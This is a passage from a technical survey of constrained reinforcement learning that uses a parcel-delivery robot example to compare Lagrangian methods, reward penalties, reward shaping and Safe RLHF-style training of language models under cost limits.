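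Parcel deliveries end after two moves at most and have $\gamma = 1$, so $x$ can simply count expected visits per delivery. Let $x_S$ and $x_L$ be the frequencies of the short and long routes, and $x_W$ that of "continue" on the wet floor. The short route pays 9 on average before any crossing, since it delivers directly with probability 0.9. The linear programme is

$$\max\; 9x_S + 10x_W + 6x_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_S + x_L = 1, \;\; x_W = 0.1\,x_S, \;\; x_W \le 0.05$$

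The solution is $x_S = x_L = 0.5$ and $x_W = 0.05$. The robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each delivery to choose its route, and earns $4.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 8$ on average. A robot that cannot randomise or remember earlier deliveries has to take the long route every time and earns 6.

Some designers would accept that loss because, as Szepesvári notes, it is hard to justify a system that decides at random how to treat a customer or steer a car. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Even deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets the limits is NP-hard, because the question includes the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once. If randomness is allowed, little of it is needed, since with $n$ limits some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

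### A price for each crossing

The Lagrangian method replaces the side condition with a price. It subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] - \xi\Big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. Even so, a designer who knew the right $\lambda$ may still need to account for the constraint.

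The delivery example shows what goes wrong. If the robot takes the short route with probability $q$, then $L = 6 + 4q - \lambda(0.1q - 0.05)$.

| Probability of short route | Average reward | Average crossings | $L$ at $\lambda = 30$ | $L$ at $\lambda = 40$ | $L$ at $\lambda = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.05 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

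If the fixed penalty is below 40, the robot always takes the short route and breaks the limit. Above 40, it never takes that route and leaves the allowance unused. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including those that break the limit on average, so no fixed penalty makes choosing by a fair coin flip the only best policy.

The multiplier $\lambda = 40$ does give the right value. It makes the best achievable $L$ as small as possible, and that minimum is 8, the optimum of the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a proof that these two values agree for CMDPs in general, even though the problem is not convex in the policy and such agreement often fails for non-convex problems. The paper adds that the optimal multiplier may still give little information about the optimal policy. In the parcel robot example, it gives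 none.

Szepesvári has an even smaller example. There are two states, left and right. In the right state, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 under the main reward $r_0$ and 1 under a second reward $r_1$. In the left state, it can stay for 0 under both, or move right for 1 under $r_0$ and −1 under $r_1$. Only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$), and the average of $r_1$ must be at least 0. If runs start on the left with probability $\beta$ and the agent stays there with probability $p$, the constraint becomes

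$$p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}$$

The main reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent chooses the smallest $p$ that the constraint allows. If $\beta$ is at most 0.5, it chooses $p = 0$ and always moves. If $\beta = 1$, it always stays. For $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, it has to randomise. At $\beta = 0.75$, it stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5, while the only deterministic policy within the limit earns 0.25. The right multiplier is 1, so the combined reward is the sum of the two rewards. Moving then earns $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as staying, so again every choice ties.

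His general argument starts from the fact that every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. If solving the MDP with the right multiplier were enough to solve the CMDP, some deterministic policy would solve the CMDP, and in these examples none does. The CMDP's solution maximises $L$, but so do other policies that break the limit or earn less reward than it allows.

He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play gives that opponent no way to gain by changing strategy. In a CMDP, the policy has to remain best even if the multiplier can change in response to it.

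### Adjusting the price during training

Learning algorithms therefore keep changing the multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The agent learns two value estimates, one for reward and one for cost. The policy moves toward higher $L$, and the multiplier follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + b\,(\text{average cost} - \xi)\}$$

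with step size $b$. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer starts at $\lambda = 0$ with $b = 20$ and finds the best policy exactly after each update. At first the robot always takes the short route, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so $\lambda$ rises by 1 per round. For 40 rounds the robot crosses the wet floor twice as often as the limit allows. When $\lambda$ reaches 40, the routes tie, and we assume the robot picks the long one. $\lambda$ then drops to 39, and the robot goes back to the short route. From then on it alternates, taking each route in half of the rounds. This is right on average, but the policy in any single round is wrong.

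Szepesvári argues that most papers on learning in CMDPs make this behaviour likely by adapting the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, and he recommends the reverse. In his simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settles on the correct mixture when it adapts more slowly than the multiplier, but keeps swinging between the extremes when it adapts faster. He had not seen a complete proof that his version works, and he was worried that it converged slowly and with oscillations even on such a simple problem.

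Another remedy is to accept the swings and average them out. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, treat the problem as a game in which a "cost player" sets a new reward each round and a "policy player" learns to maximise it. They prove that if both players learn well enough, the average of the policies' visit frequencies converges to a solution, with an error that can shrink as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. The result covers any problem whose goal is a convex function of the visit frequencies, including CMDPs. The "reward" in the title is one that keeps changing, because no single fixed reward is enough for some of these problems.

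Averaging works well for a parcel robot, which can draw one of its old policies at random each morning, but it is less convenient if each policy is a large neural network. Researchers have therefore also tried to make the swings smaller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a feedback controller to regulate the cost, much like room temperature. The controller estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary multiplier update is a special case of this method, as is an earlier version that also reacts to the trend in the cost.

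The augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic term to $L$. For the parcel robot, this could be $-\frac{\kappa}{2}(0.1q - 0.05)^2$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\kappa = 400$, the fair coin still scores 8, but both pure routes now score 7.5, so they no longer tie with the coin. The extra term depends on the average number of crossings, so the designer cannot write it as a fixed reward for each transition.

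*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that the augmented version reduced oscillation and reached the safety threshold sooner. Its own method, ALGD, combines the augmented Lagrangian with a diffusion model, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The paper compares running times on Safety Gym:

| Method | Training time (seconds) | Evaluation time (seconds) |
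|---|---|---|
| SAC with ordinary Lagrangian | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| SAC with augmented Lagrangian | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| CAL | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| ALGD | 28.6 | 4.9 |

The curved term adds no noticeable time to SAC, but the diffusion model nearly triples the training time. These figures measure only speed, so they don't show which method gives the best reward within a limit.

### How the agent uses its allowance

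An agent that solves a CMDP exactly will use the whole allowance whenever doing so increases its reward. The parcel robot crosses the wet floor on 5% of deliveries because the designer permitted 5%, and it doesn't try to cross less often. If the floor were drier, so that the short route crossed a wet patch only 1% of the time, the robot would take that route on every delivery because it would still be under the limit.

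Unlike a fixed penalty, the limit holds however large the reward is. If the short route earned 10 million instead of 10, the robot would still take it on only half its deliveries. The multiplier would have to rise from 40 to about 100 million to keep the two routes equally good, which is one reason learning the multiplier can take a long time.

The limit offers little protection on any particular run, because a run can go over the average without violating the constraint. Over 100 deliveries, the expected number of crossings is five. With independent coin tosses, the actual number exceeds five about 38% of the time and reaches ten or more about 3% of the time.

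An agent can also offset harm in one place with good behaviour in another. In Szepesvári's two-state example with $\beta = 0.5$, every run scores −1 on the constrained reward if it starts on the left and 1 if it starts on the right, so the average is 0 and the policy is acceptable. If the two states were two groups of people, one group would bear all the harm. A designer who objects can set a separate limit for each starting state, which leaves less room for such trade-offs and usually lowers the reward.

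### What a single reward can express

Szepesvári wrote his post partly in response to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concluded that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints on value, but he also thought that better methods for ordinary MDPs would help with CMDPs, since the gradient algorithms carry over.

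Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result. They consider an agent with several reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and a rule for ranking policies by their values $J_1, \dots, J_k$ under those rewards. They show in Theorem 1 that if any single reward function produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum $\sum_i w_i R_i$ does too. So if no weighted sum can reproduce a rule's ranking, no reward function on the same states and actions can.

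Their rule for a constrained objective sets a threshold $c$ for $J_1$. Policies below the threshold are ranked by $J_1$, and policies that meet it rank above them, in order of $J_2$. For the parcel robot, $J_1$ is minus the average number of crossings, $c = -0.05$, and $J_2$ is the delivery reward. As the probability $q$ of taking the short route rises from 0 to 0.5, the policies get better because they earn more within the limit. Beyond 0.5 they get worse because they exceed the limit by more and more. With a single reward, a policy's value is linear in $q$, so it can't rise and then fall as this ranking does.

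Corollary 5 says that no reward function reproduces this ranking, with three exceptions:

- The two rewards already rank all policies the same way.
- No policy gets above the threshold ($\max_\pi J_1 \le c$), so the agent should just maximise $R_1$.
- Every policy meets the threshold ($\min_\pi J_1 \ge c$), so the agent should just maximise $R_2$.

The version in the appendix leaves out the case where every policy meets the threshold, but the reasoning for it is sound. The case where no policy exceeds the threshold needs more care. Under a ban on crossings, the threshold is zero and the best policies reach it exactly. If two routes without crossings were worth 6 and 5, the rule would prefer the one worth 6, while $R_1$ would rate them equally. The ranking is lexicographic, since fewer crossings come first and reward only breaks ties. Another of Skalse and Abate's corollaries shows that a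 single reward can't generally express a lexicographic ranking either.

This is consistent with the fact that a large enough penalty can make a finite MDP's optimal policy obey a ban, because that only requires the reward to make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is just one deterministic, memoryless policy, some reward always makes it optimal, such as one that gives 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others. They want a reward that also ranks every pair of policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the true optimum. The reward therefore has to favour the better of two imperfect policies as well.

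A designer who can solve the problem exactly, as with the parcel robot, cares only about which policy is best. A reward can then be enough to express a ban, but not a limit on average cost, because the best policy under such a limit may randomise. The paper's appendix shows that any policy that mixes optimal actions is itself optimal, so no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy. The same is true of choosing between two routes by tossing a fair coin.

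In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) investigate exactly which goals a reward can express. They start from preferences over probability distributions of whole histories. They prove that a reward function, with a discount factor that may vary between transitions, captures such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how the preferences treat delay.

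They agree that constrained objectives generally have no such reward, but they trace the failure to the objective, which breaks the axiom of independence. Independence says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Their own example uses four abstract histories, and the parcel robot behaves the same way:

- A is the fair coin between routes, with 0.05 crossings and a reward of 8. B is always the short route, with 0.1 crossings and a reward of 10. The constraint favours A, since B is over the limit.
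- C is always the long route. Mixing A equally with C gives 0.025 crossings and a reward of 7. Mixing B equally with C gives 0.05 crossings and a reward of 8. Both are within the limit, so the constraint now favours the mixture with B.

Adding memory to the state can fix some violations of the axiom about delay, but it doesn't help here because the reversal occurs even between distributions over complete histories.

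The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree on whether a sensible goal can violate independence. The axiom is persuasive for someone who knows how heavily to penalize a crossing. That person doesn't need a limit, because the robot should always take the short route if the penalty is below 40 and never take it if the penalty is above 40. But people often use limits because they can't agree on a penalty or because a regulator has imposed the limit. A designer in that position has a clear goal that a single fixed reward can't express.

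### Limits on the probability of failure

A limit on the chance of failure also makes it harder to decide which actions to delete. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries, and the chance of any crossing must stay at or below 15%. Taking the short route once carries a 10% risk, and taking it twice carries 19%. The designer therefore can't decide whether to permit the short route on the first delivery without knowing the robot's policy for the second.

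Under a ban, the agent can combine the actions left after deletion in any way without risk. With a positive limit, each action uses up some of the allowance, so several actions that are acceptable separately may be too risky together. Maeda and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a threshold strict enough for the worst combination.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learner can get stuck. They seek a deterministic policy that, in every state, takes the best action among those whose failure probability is within the limit. Their example has two ordinary states, a goal and a failure state. In state 1, the agent chooses left, toward failure, or right, toward state 2. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and the other way otherwise. From state 2, it reaches the goal with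 probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to state 1. Every step carries a penalty of 1, so going left is better for the agent because it ends the run sooner. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85.

| Action now | Risk if the agent goes right on later visits | Risk if it goes left on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Right | 0.59 | 0.73 |

An agent that plans to go right calculates a risk of 0.82 for going left, which is within the limit, so it switches to left. But now it will also go left on later visits, which raises the risk to 0.89, over the limit. It switches back to right, again calculates a risk of 0.82 for going left, and repeats the cycle forever.

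Lee and colleagues address this by remembering failed tests. Once an action has exceeded the limit at some stage of the calculation, it stays excluded, and the agent settles on going right with a risk of 0.59. For larger problems, they extend the calculation one step of lookahead at a time and use estimates that tend to overstate the risk. The result is stable and cautious, but it leaves much of the allowed risk of 0.85 unused. An agent that chose at random at the start of each run, with probability 0.88 of always going left and 0.12 of always going right, would use almost exactly the full amount. Lee and colleagues rule this out because they want decisions that people can explain.

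### Training language models under a limit

The largest recent use of CMDPs is in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people prefer, with a second model, trained on their choices, supplying the reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated them. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The comparisons train a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$, and the language model then solves

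$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response and $d$ the limit. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, using a moving average of recent costs to judge whether the model is over the limit. Both scores arrive only at the end of a response.

The method also penalises the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the version before this training, with a weight $\beta$. This changes the earlier conclusion about fixed multipliers, because for any given multiplier the penalised problem has exactly one best policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$, so ties no longer occur. Suppose the parcel robot had such a penalty with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that takes the short route 80% of the time. A multiplier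 of about 53.9 would then make it take the short route exactly half the time. This result doesn't contradict Szepesvári's, because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities and so isn't an ordinary reward. The designer still has to find the right multiplier, and an approximate training method may still oscillate around it.

The limit guarantees less than the word "safe" suggests. It applies to the average cost over prompts and responses, so a model can be harmful on a few prompts if it is harmless enough on the rest. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the limit on expected cost a relaxation of the aim to keep outputs within a threshold. In its account of Safe RLHF, costs can also be negative, so nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. A limit of zero therefore bans harmful responses only if costs are never negative.

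Work since 2025 has kept the basic problem but changed how to solve it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* addresses the large amount of memory and computing time that Safe RLHF needs to train three models, and learns more directly from the comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for updates whose final policy converges. This matters because developers normally release the last model rather than an average of all the earlier ones.

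*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Safe RLHF objective, with reward and cost models from the same project, and caps the multiplier at a chosen maximum. The cap keeps the updates bounded, but it must be high enough to enforce the limit. With a cap of 30, the parcel robot would always take the short route and stay over its limit.

The method has also been applied to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model with a learned world simulator and a multiplier that adjusts with the average safety cost. It avoids a fixed penalty because the result would depend heavily on the chosen weight, and a run that earns enough reward could still be favored even when it exceeds the cost budget.

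Chittepu and colleagues describe two successors to Safe RLHF that move away from a plain limit on average cost. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, which addresses the risk that a model meets the limit only on the data used to check it. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so many harmless responses can't offset a few very harmful ones.

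## Putting the constraint in the reward

A designer can leave the dynamics alone and change the reward instead. For the parcel robot, this means subtracting a penalty whenever it moves onto the wet floor. Whether the penalty changes the robot's route depends on how large it is and whether the robot can make up the loss later in the same run.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards to guide an agent through a task that it would otherwise learn slowly, but a careless bonus can change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, moving forward and then back earns $2 - 1 = 1$. Without discounting, the agent does better by repeating this forever than by finishing. Similarly, in a 1998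 experiment, a simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point because it gained reward by approaching the goal and lost none by moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each transition the reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

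If $\gamma = 1$, the potential must be zero in absorbing states. When the bicycle moves back, it now loses any bonus it gained by moving forward.

To see that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation, and add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ inside the bracket:

$$v_*(s) - \Phi(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma\big(v_*(s') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

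This is the Bellman equation for the MDP with reward $R + F$, so the optimal values of that MDP are $v_* - \Phi$. In each state $s$, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best actions stay the same.

Shaping in this strict sense cannot impose a constraint. Suppose the designer gives the wet floor a potential of −1,000 and every other state a potential of 0. The robot loses 1,000 when it enters the wet floor and gets 1,000 back when it leaves, so a delivery with a crossing is still worth 10. The loss is permanent only if the run can end on the wet floor without the potential returning to zero, and then the change is an ordinary penalty.

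Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with different value estimates. The potential of −1,000 is therefore equivalent to a low initial estimate of the wet floor's value. The robot may avoid the short route for a while, but the effect wears off if it keeps trying that route.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some MDP. But it may not do so in the MDP at hand. For example, a penalty of 20 for each crossing isn't a shaping reward, but it lowers the short route's value only from 10 to 8, and the robot still takes that route.

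### How large a penalty must be

As with the fixed multipliers, the parcel robot changes routes when the penalty $w$ for each crossing exceeds 40. This threshold is the reward it gains by taking the short route, 4, divided by the chance of a crossing, 0.1. If that chance were 0.001, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000. (The termination reward had to be only below −30 because a stopped robot also lost the 10 for its delivery.)

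The designer could instead penalise choosing the short route, whatever happens on it. Any penalty above 4 is then enough, regardless of the chance of a crossing. But the designer would need to know which actions are dangerous, and could then simply delete them.

The same reasoning gives a condition for any finite MDP. Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$, with the same discounting, and let $V_{\text{ban}}$ be the highest reward of any policy that never incurs a cost. The penalty enforces the ban if

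$$w > \max_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi) > 0} \frac{J_r(\pi) - V_{\text{ban}}}{J_c(\pi)}$$

where the maximum runs over deterministic policies that look only at the current state. There are finitely many of these, so the threshold is finite. Above it, each of them that can break the ban scores less than $V_{\text{ban}}$. Randomising doesn't help, because it only averages over such policies. The optimal policies are then the same as after action deletion.

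This equivalence requires that some policy can obey the ban from the start, that the penalty applies to every violation, and that the agent finds an optimal policy. When no policy can obey the ban, the two methods give different results. For example, if the long route also crosses the wet floor once in 1,000 deliveries, deletion leaves the robot with no action. With a penalty above about 40.4, the robot would take the long route, which is what most designers would want.

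### Charging only for the excess

An ordinary penalty also applies to costs that the designer is willing to allow. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises only runs that exceed the limit. In its example, the limit is 4, and the agent can get a reward of 8 with a cost of 5 or a reward of 3 with a cost of 3. If every unit of cost carries a penalty $\lambda$, the permitted run becomes the better choice when $8 - 5\lambda < 3 - 3\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 2.5. If only runs over the limit are penalised, the condition is $8 - 5\lambda < 3$, and any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough.

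A large enough penalty of this kind also provably keeps the average cost within the limit. But as the penalty grows without bound, it becomes a limit on every run, which may be stricter than the designer intended.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed weight $\lambda$ to penalize the amount by which the average cost $J_c$ exceeds its limit $d$. The objective is $J_r - \lambda \max(0, J_c - d)$, where $J_r$ is the average reward. If $J_r$ always lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then setting $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ ensures that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. A policy with a larger excess would incur a penalty above $R_{\max}$ and score below 0, while the best policy within the limit scores at least 0.

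For the parcel robot with a limit of 0.05 crossings per delivery, the formula gives $\lambda = 1{,}000$ to keep the excess below 0.01, but any $\lambda$ above 40 makes the fair coin the only optimal policy. However, this penalty isn't a reward for individual transitions, and neither is the extra term in the augmented Lagrangian.

### Estimating the threshold

The general condition is exact but hardly practical, because a designer who could compute it would already know the best policy under the ban. Two groups have looked for thresholds that depend on simpler features of the problem.

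Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study deterministic systems in which failure ends the run. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal under it avoids failure from all viable states and is also the best policy for the constrained task. Outside the viable states, failure is unavoidable, but it may take up to $T$ steps. The penalty is sufficient if it exceeds

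$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\, r_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]$$

Here $r_U$ is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the constraint. The term $r_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leaves the viable states or stays outside them, and $r_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent viable. The bracket compares the most an agent could gain on its way to failure with the least it could get by staying safe. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives late.

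This delay can matter more than any other factor. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls. The penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five. They therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, in this case leaving the shelf.

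They also computed the penalty for a simplified satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and three different task rewards.

| Task reward | Penalty that makes the value function safe |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target, 0 otherwise | Any positive number |
| 1 for being near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for high speed, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

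Designers often use rewards like the last two to speed up learning. One rewards the satellite for being in the right place at a speed that makes a crash unavoidable. The other lowers the total reward for staying safe. Designers can often use a smaller penalty if they remove such incentives from the task reward.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow random transitions. Entering an unsafe state ends the run, and they ask how low the reward there must be for the optimal policy to minimise the chance of ending up in one. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is

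$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish a run. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across states, in the probability of ending safely, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

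In their smallest example, the safe goal is two steps away, the unsafe state is one step away and every step costs 1. The formula gives −2, which is exactly the threshold. For the parcel robot, the wet floor is an unsafe end state, task rewards run from 0 to 10, $D = 1$ and $C = 0.1$. The formula gives −100, but the true threshold is −30. The formula's value is this far below the threshold because it has to work for any task rewards in the same range. For example, if the long route were worth 0, the threshold would be −90.

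The theorem also states that any reward above the Minmax penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. This is wrong, because a reward of −50 is already enough to make the parcel robot's optimal policy safe. The formula can also fail because of how $C$ is defined. If the building had a second long route, policies that differed only in which long route they used would be equally safe, so $C$ would be zero and the formula would be undefined, unless the designer compared only policies that differ in safety.

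Since $D$ and $C$ are hard to measure, the practical algorithm sets the penalty to the lowest value estimate seen so far minus the highest, which amounts to assuming $C = 1$. For the parcel robot, accurate estimates would give a penalty of −10, and the robot would keep taking the short route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the estimates to fall further with each accident in a random environment, but nothing guarantees that they fall far enough.

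In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten training runs, the algorithm failed much less often than an ordinary learner and two algorithms for constrained MDPs, but it also earned less reward. In another experiment, on a small grid with lava, it learned a larger penalty when the agent slipped more often.

### The cheapest change to the reward

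A designer may also want to change the reward as little as possible, perhaps because the extra rewards are real payments. In the problem studied by Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, the designer lists the permitted actions in each state and looks for the smallest change after which every deterministic policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum uses only permitted actions. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the individual rewards.

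They prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest change. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $\sqrt{(|S||A|)^{1-p}}$ of the optimum unless P = NP. A large enough penalty on every forbidden action will still rule those actions out. Finding the smallest change that does so is hard because the designer has to decide which permitted policies to make attractive, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the designer has already chosen a single target policy, an efficient algorithm can find approximately the smallest change.

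The problem is also easy when actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose each delivery is a single decision, with an average reward of 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one. The smallest change that favors the long route lowers the short route's reward to 8 and raises the long route's to slightly above 8. Its size is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$, compared with 4 for a penalty on the short route alone.

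For harder cases, Banihashem and colleagues designed a search algorithm that weighs the size of the reward change against lost performance. In one test, an agent could reach goals worth 50, 10 and 5, but the action leading to the 50 was forbidden. An agent heading for the 10 sometimes ended up beside the 50, so the designer would have had to change the rewards enough to outweigh the 50. The algorithm steered the agent to the 5 instead. Its combined score for reward change and lost performance was 3.82, where lower is better, compared with 14.96 for making the best permitted policy optimal. A designer who minimises the change can therefore get an agent that does its task less well.

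### A violation has a price

An agent with a penalty in its reward weighs violations against the other rewards it can get. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 50, above the required 40. The short route is now worth 5, and the robot takes the long one. If the reward for the short route is later raised from 10 to 12, that route is worth $12 - 5 = 7$, and the robot takes it again, crossing the wet floor on one delivery in ten. If the designer had used deletion instead, no reward could have had this effect.

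A penalty also implies an acceptable level of risk. At a penalty of 50, the two routes are equally good when the chance of a crossing is $4/50 = 8\%$. If the floor dried out a little and the chance fell to 5%, the robot would switch to the short route. A penalty of 4,000 lowers the acceptable chance to 0.1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses this fact to test reward functions for self-driving cars. The test compares a crash, a successful trip and staying parked. It finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward function, then converts that risk into kilometres per collision. The designer can then check whether people would accept that figure. This calculation is useful for any penalty, because a number such as 50 means little until one knows how much risk it permits.

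Unlike deletion, a penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid the wet floor. It applies to every route, including ones nobody listed, such as the one through the kitchen. If that route crosses the wet floor 10% of the time, the penalty of 50 reduces its value from 8 to 3, and the robot doesn't take it. If it crosses only 1% of the time, its value is 7.5, and the robot takes it.

### Why a huge penalty is not the answer

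In theory, a designer who doesn't know the threshold can choose a very large penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that larger penalties don't harm the optimal policy, but warn that in practice very large ones may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of several sizes for invalid actions in their strategy game. The table shows average scores over four training runs. The target score was 40.

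| Penalty per invalid action | Smallest map | Second-smallest map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, the agents on the smallest map stopped choosing invalid units altogether, but they also collected nothing.

The suppression of valid actions that Zabounidis and colleagues found in Craftax suggests one reason. They prove that if an action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, its probability in a state the agent has not reached is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ grows with every training step. $K$ grows faster the worse the action looks in the states where it is invalid. A larger penalty makes the action look worse there, so it should also suppress the action faster in states where the agent will need it.

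Rare violations also make a route's value harder to estimate. If the short route crosses the wet floor 10% of the time and the penalty is 50, the long route is better by 1. The robot needs about 900 tries of the short route to estimate its value to within 0.5 (one standard error). If the chance of crossing is 0.1% and the penalty is 5,000, the long route is still better by 1, but the same precision takes about 100,000 tries, with about 100 crossings. After its first 1,000 tries, the robot has a 37% chance of never having crossed the floor, in which case the penalty has not affected what it has learned.

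Some algorithms cannot enforce a ban with any finite penalty. Entropy regularisation, a common technique, rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that under this technique a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe up to any tolerance $\delta > 0$, but the tolerance can't be zero. With a standard form of the technique and a weight of 1 on randomness, the parcel robot takes the short route with probability

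$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.1w - 4}}$$

At $w = 50$, which would be enough for an ordinary agent, this is still 27%. At $w = 100$ it is 0.25%. The same randomness also helps by encouraging agents to stay away from states where a few bad choices would lead to failure.

The best penalty size also varies from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) penalises agents for proposing unsafe actions that a safeguard then has to correct. Every size tested worked for a pendulum, but only the larger ones reduced the number of corrections for a quadrotor. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a small penalty worked best. Teaching the agent the task first can limit the harm a penalty does to learning. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares penalties of 1 and 1,000 on quadrotor agents that start from a policy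 that can already follow the desired path, so that the penalty does not spoil early exploration.

### Where penalties have the advantage

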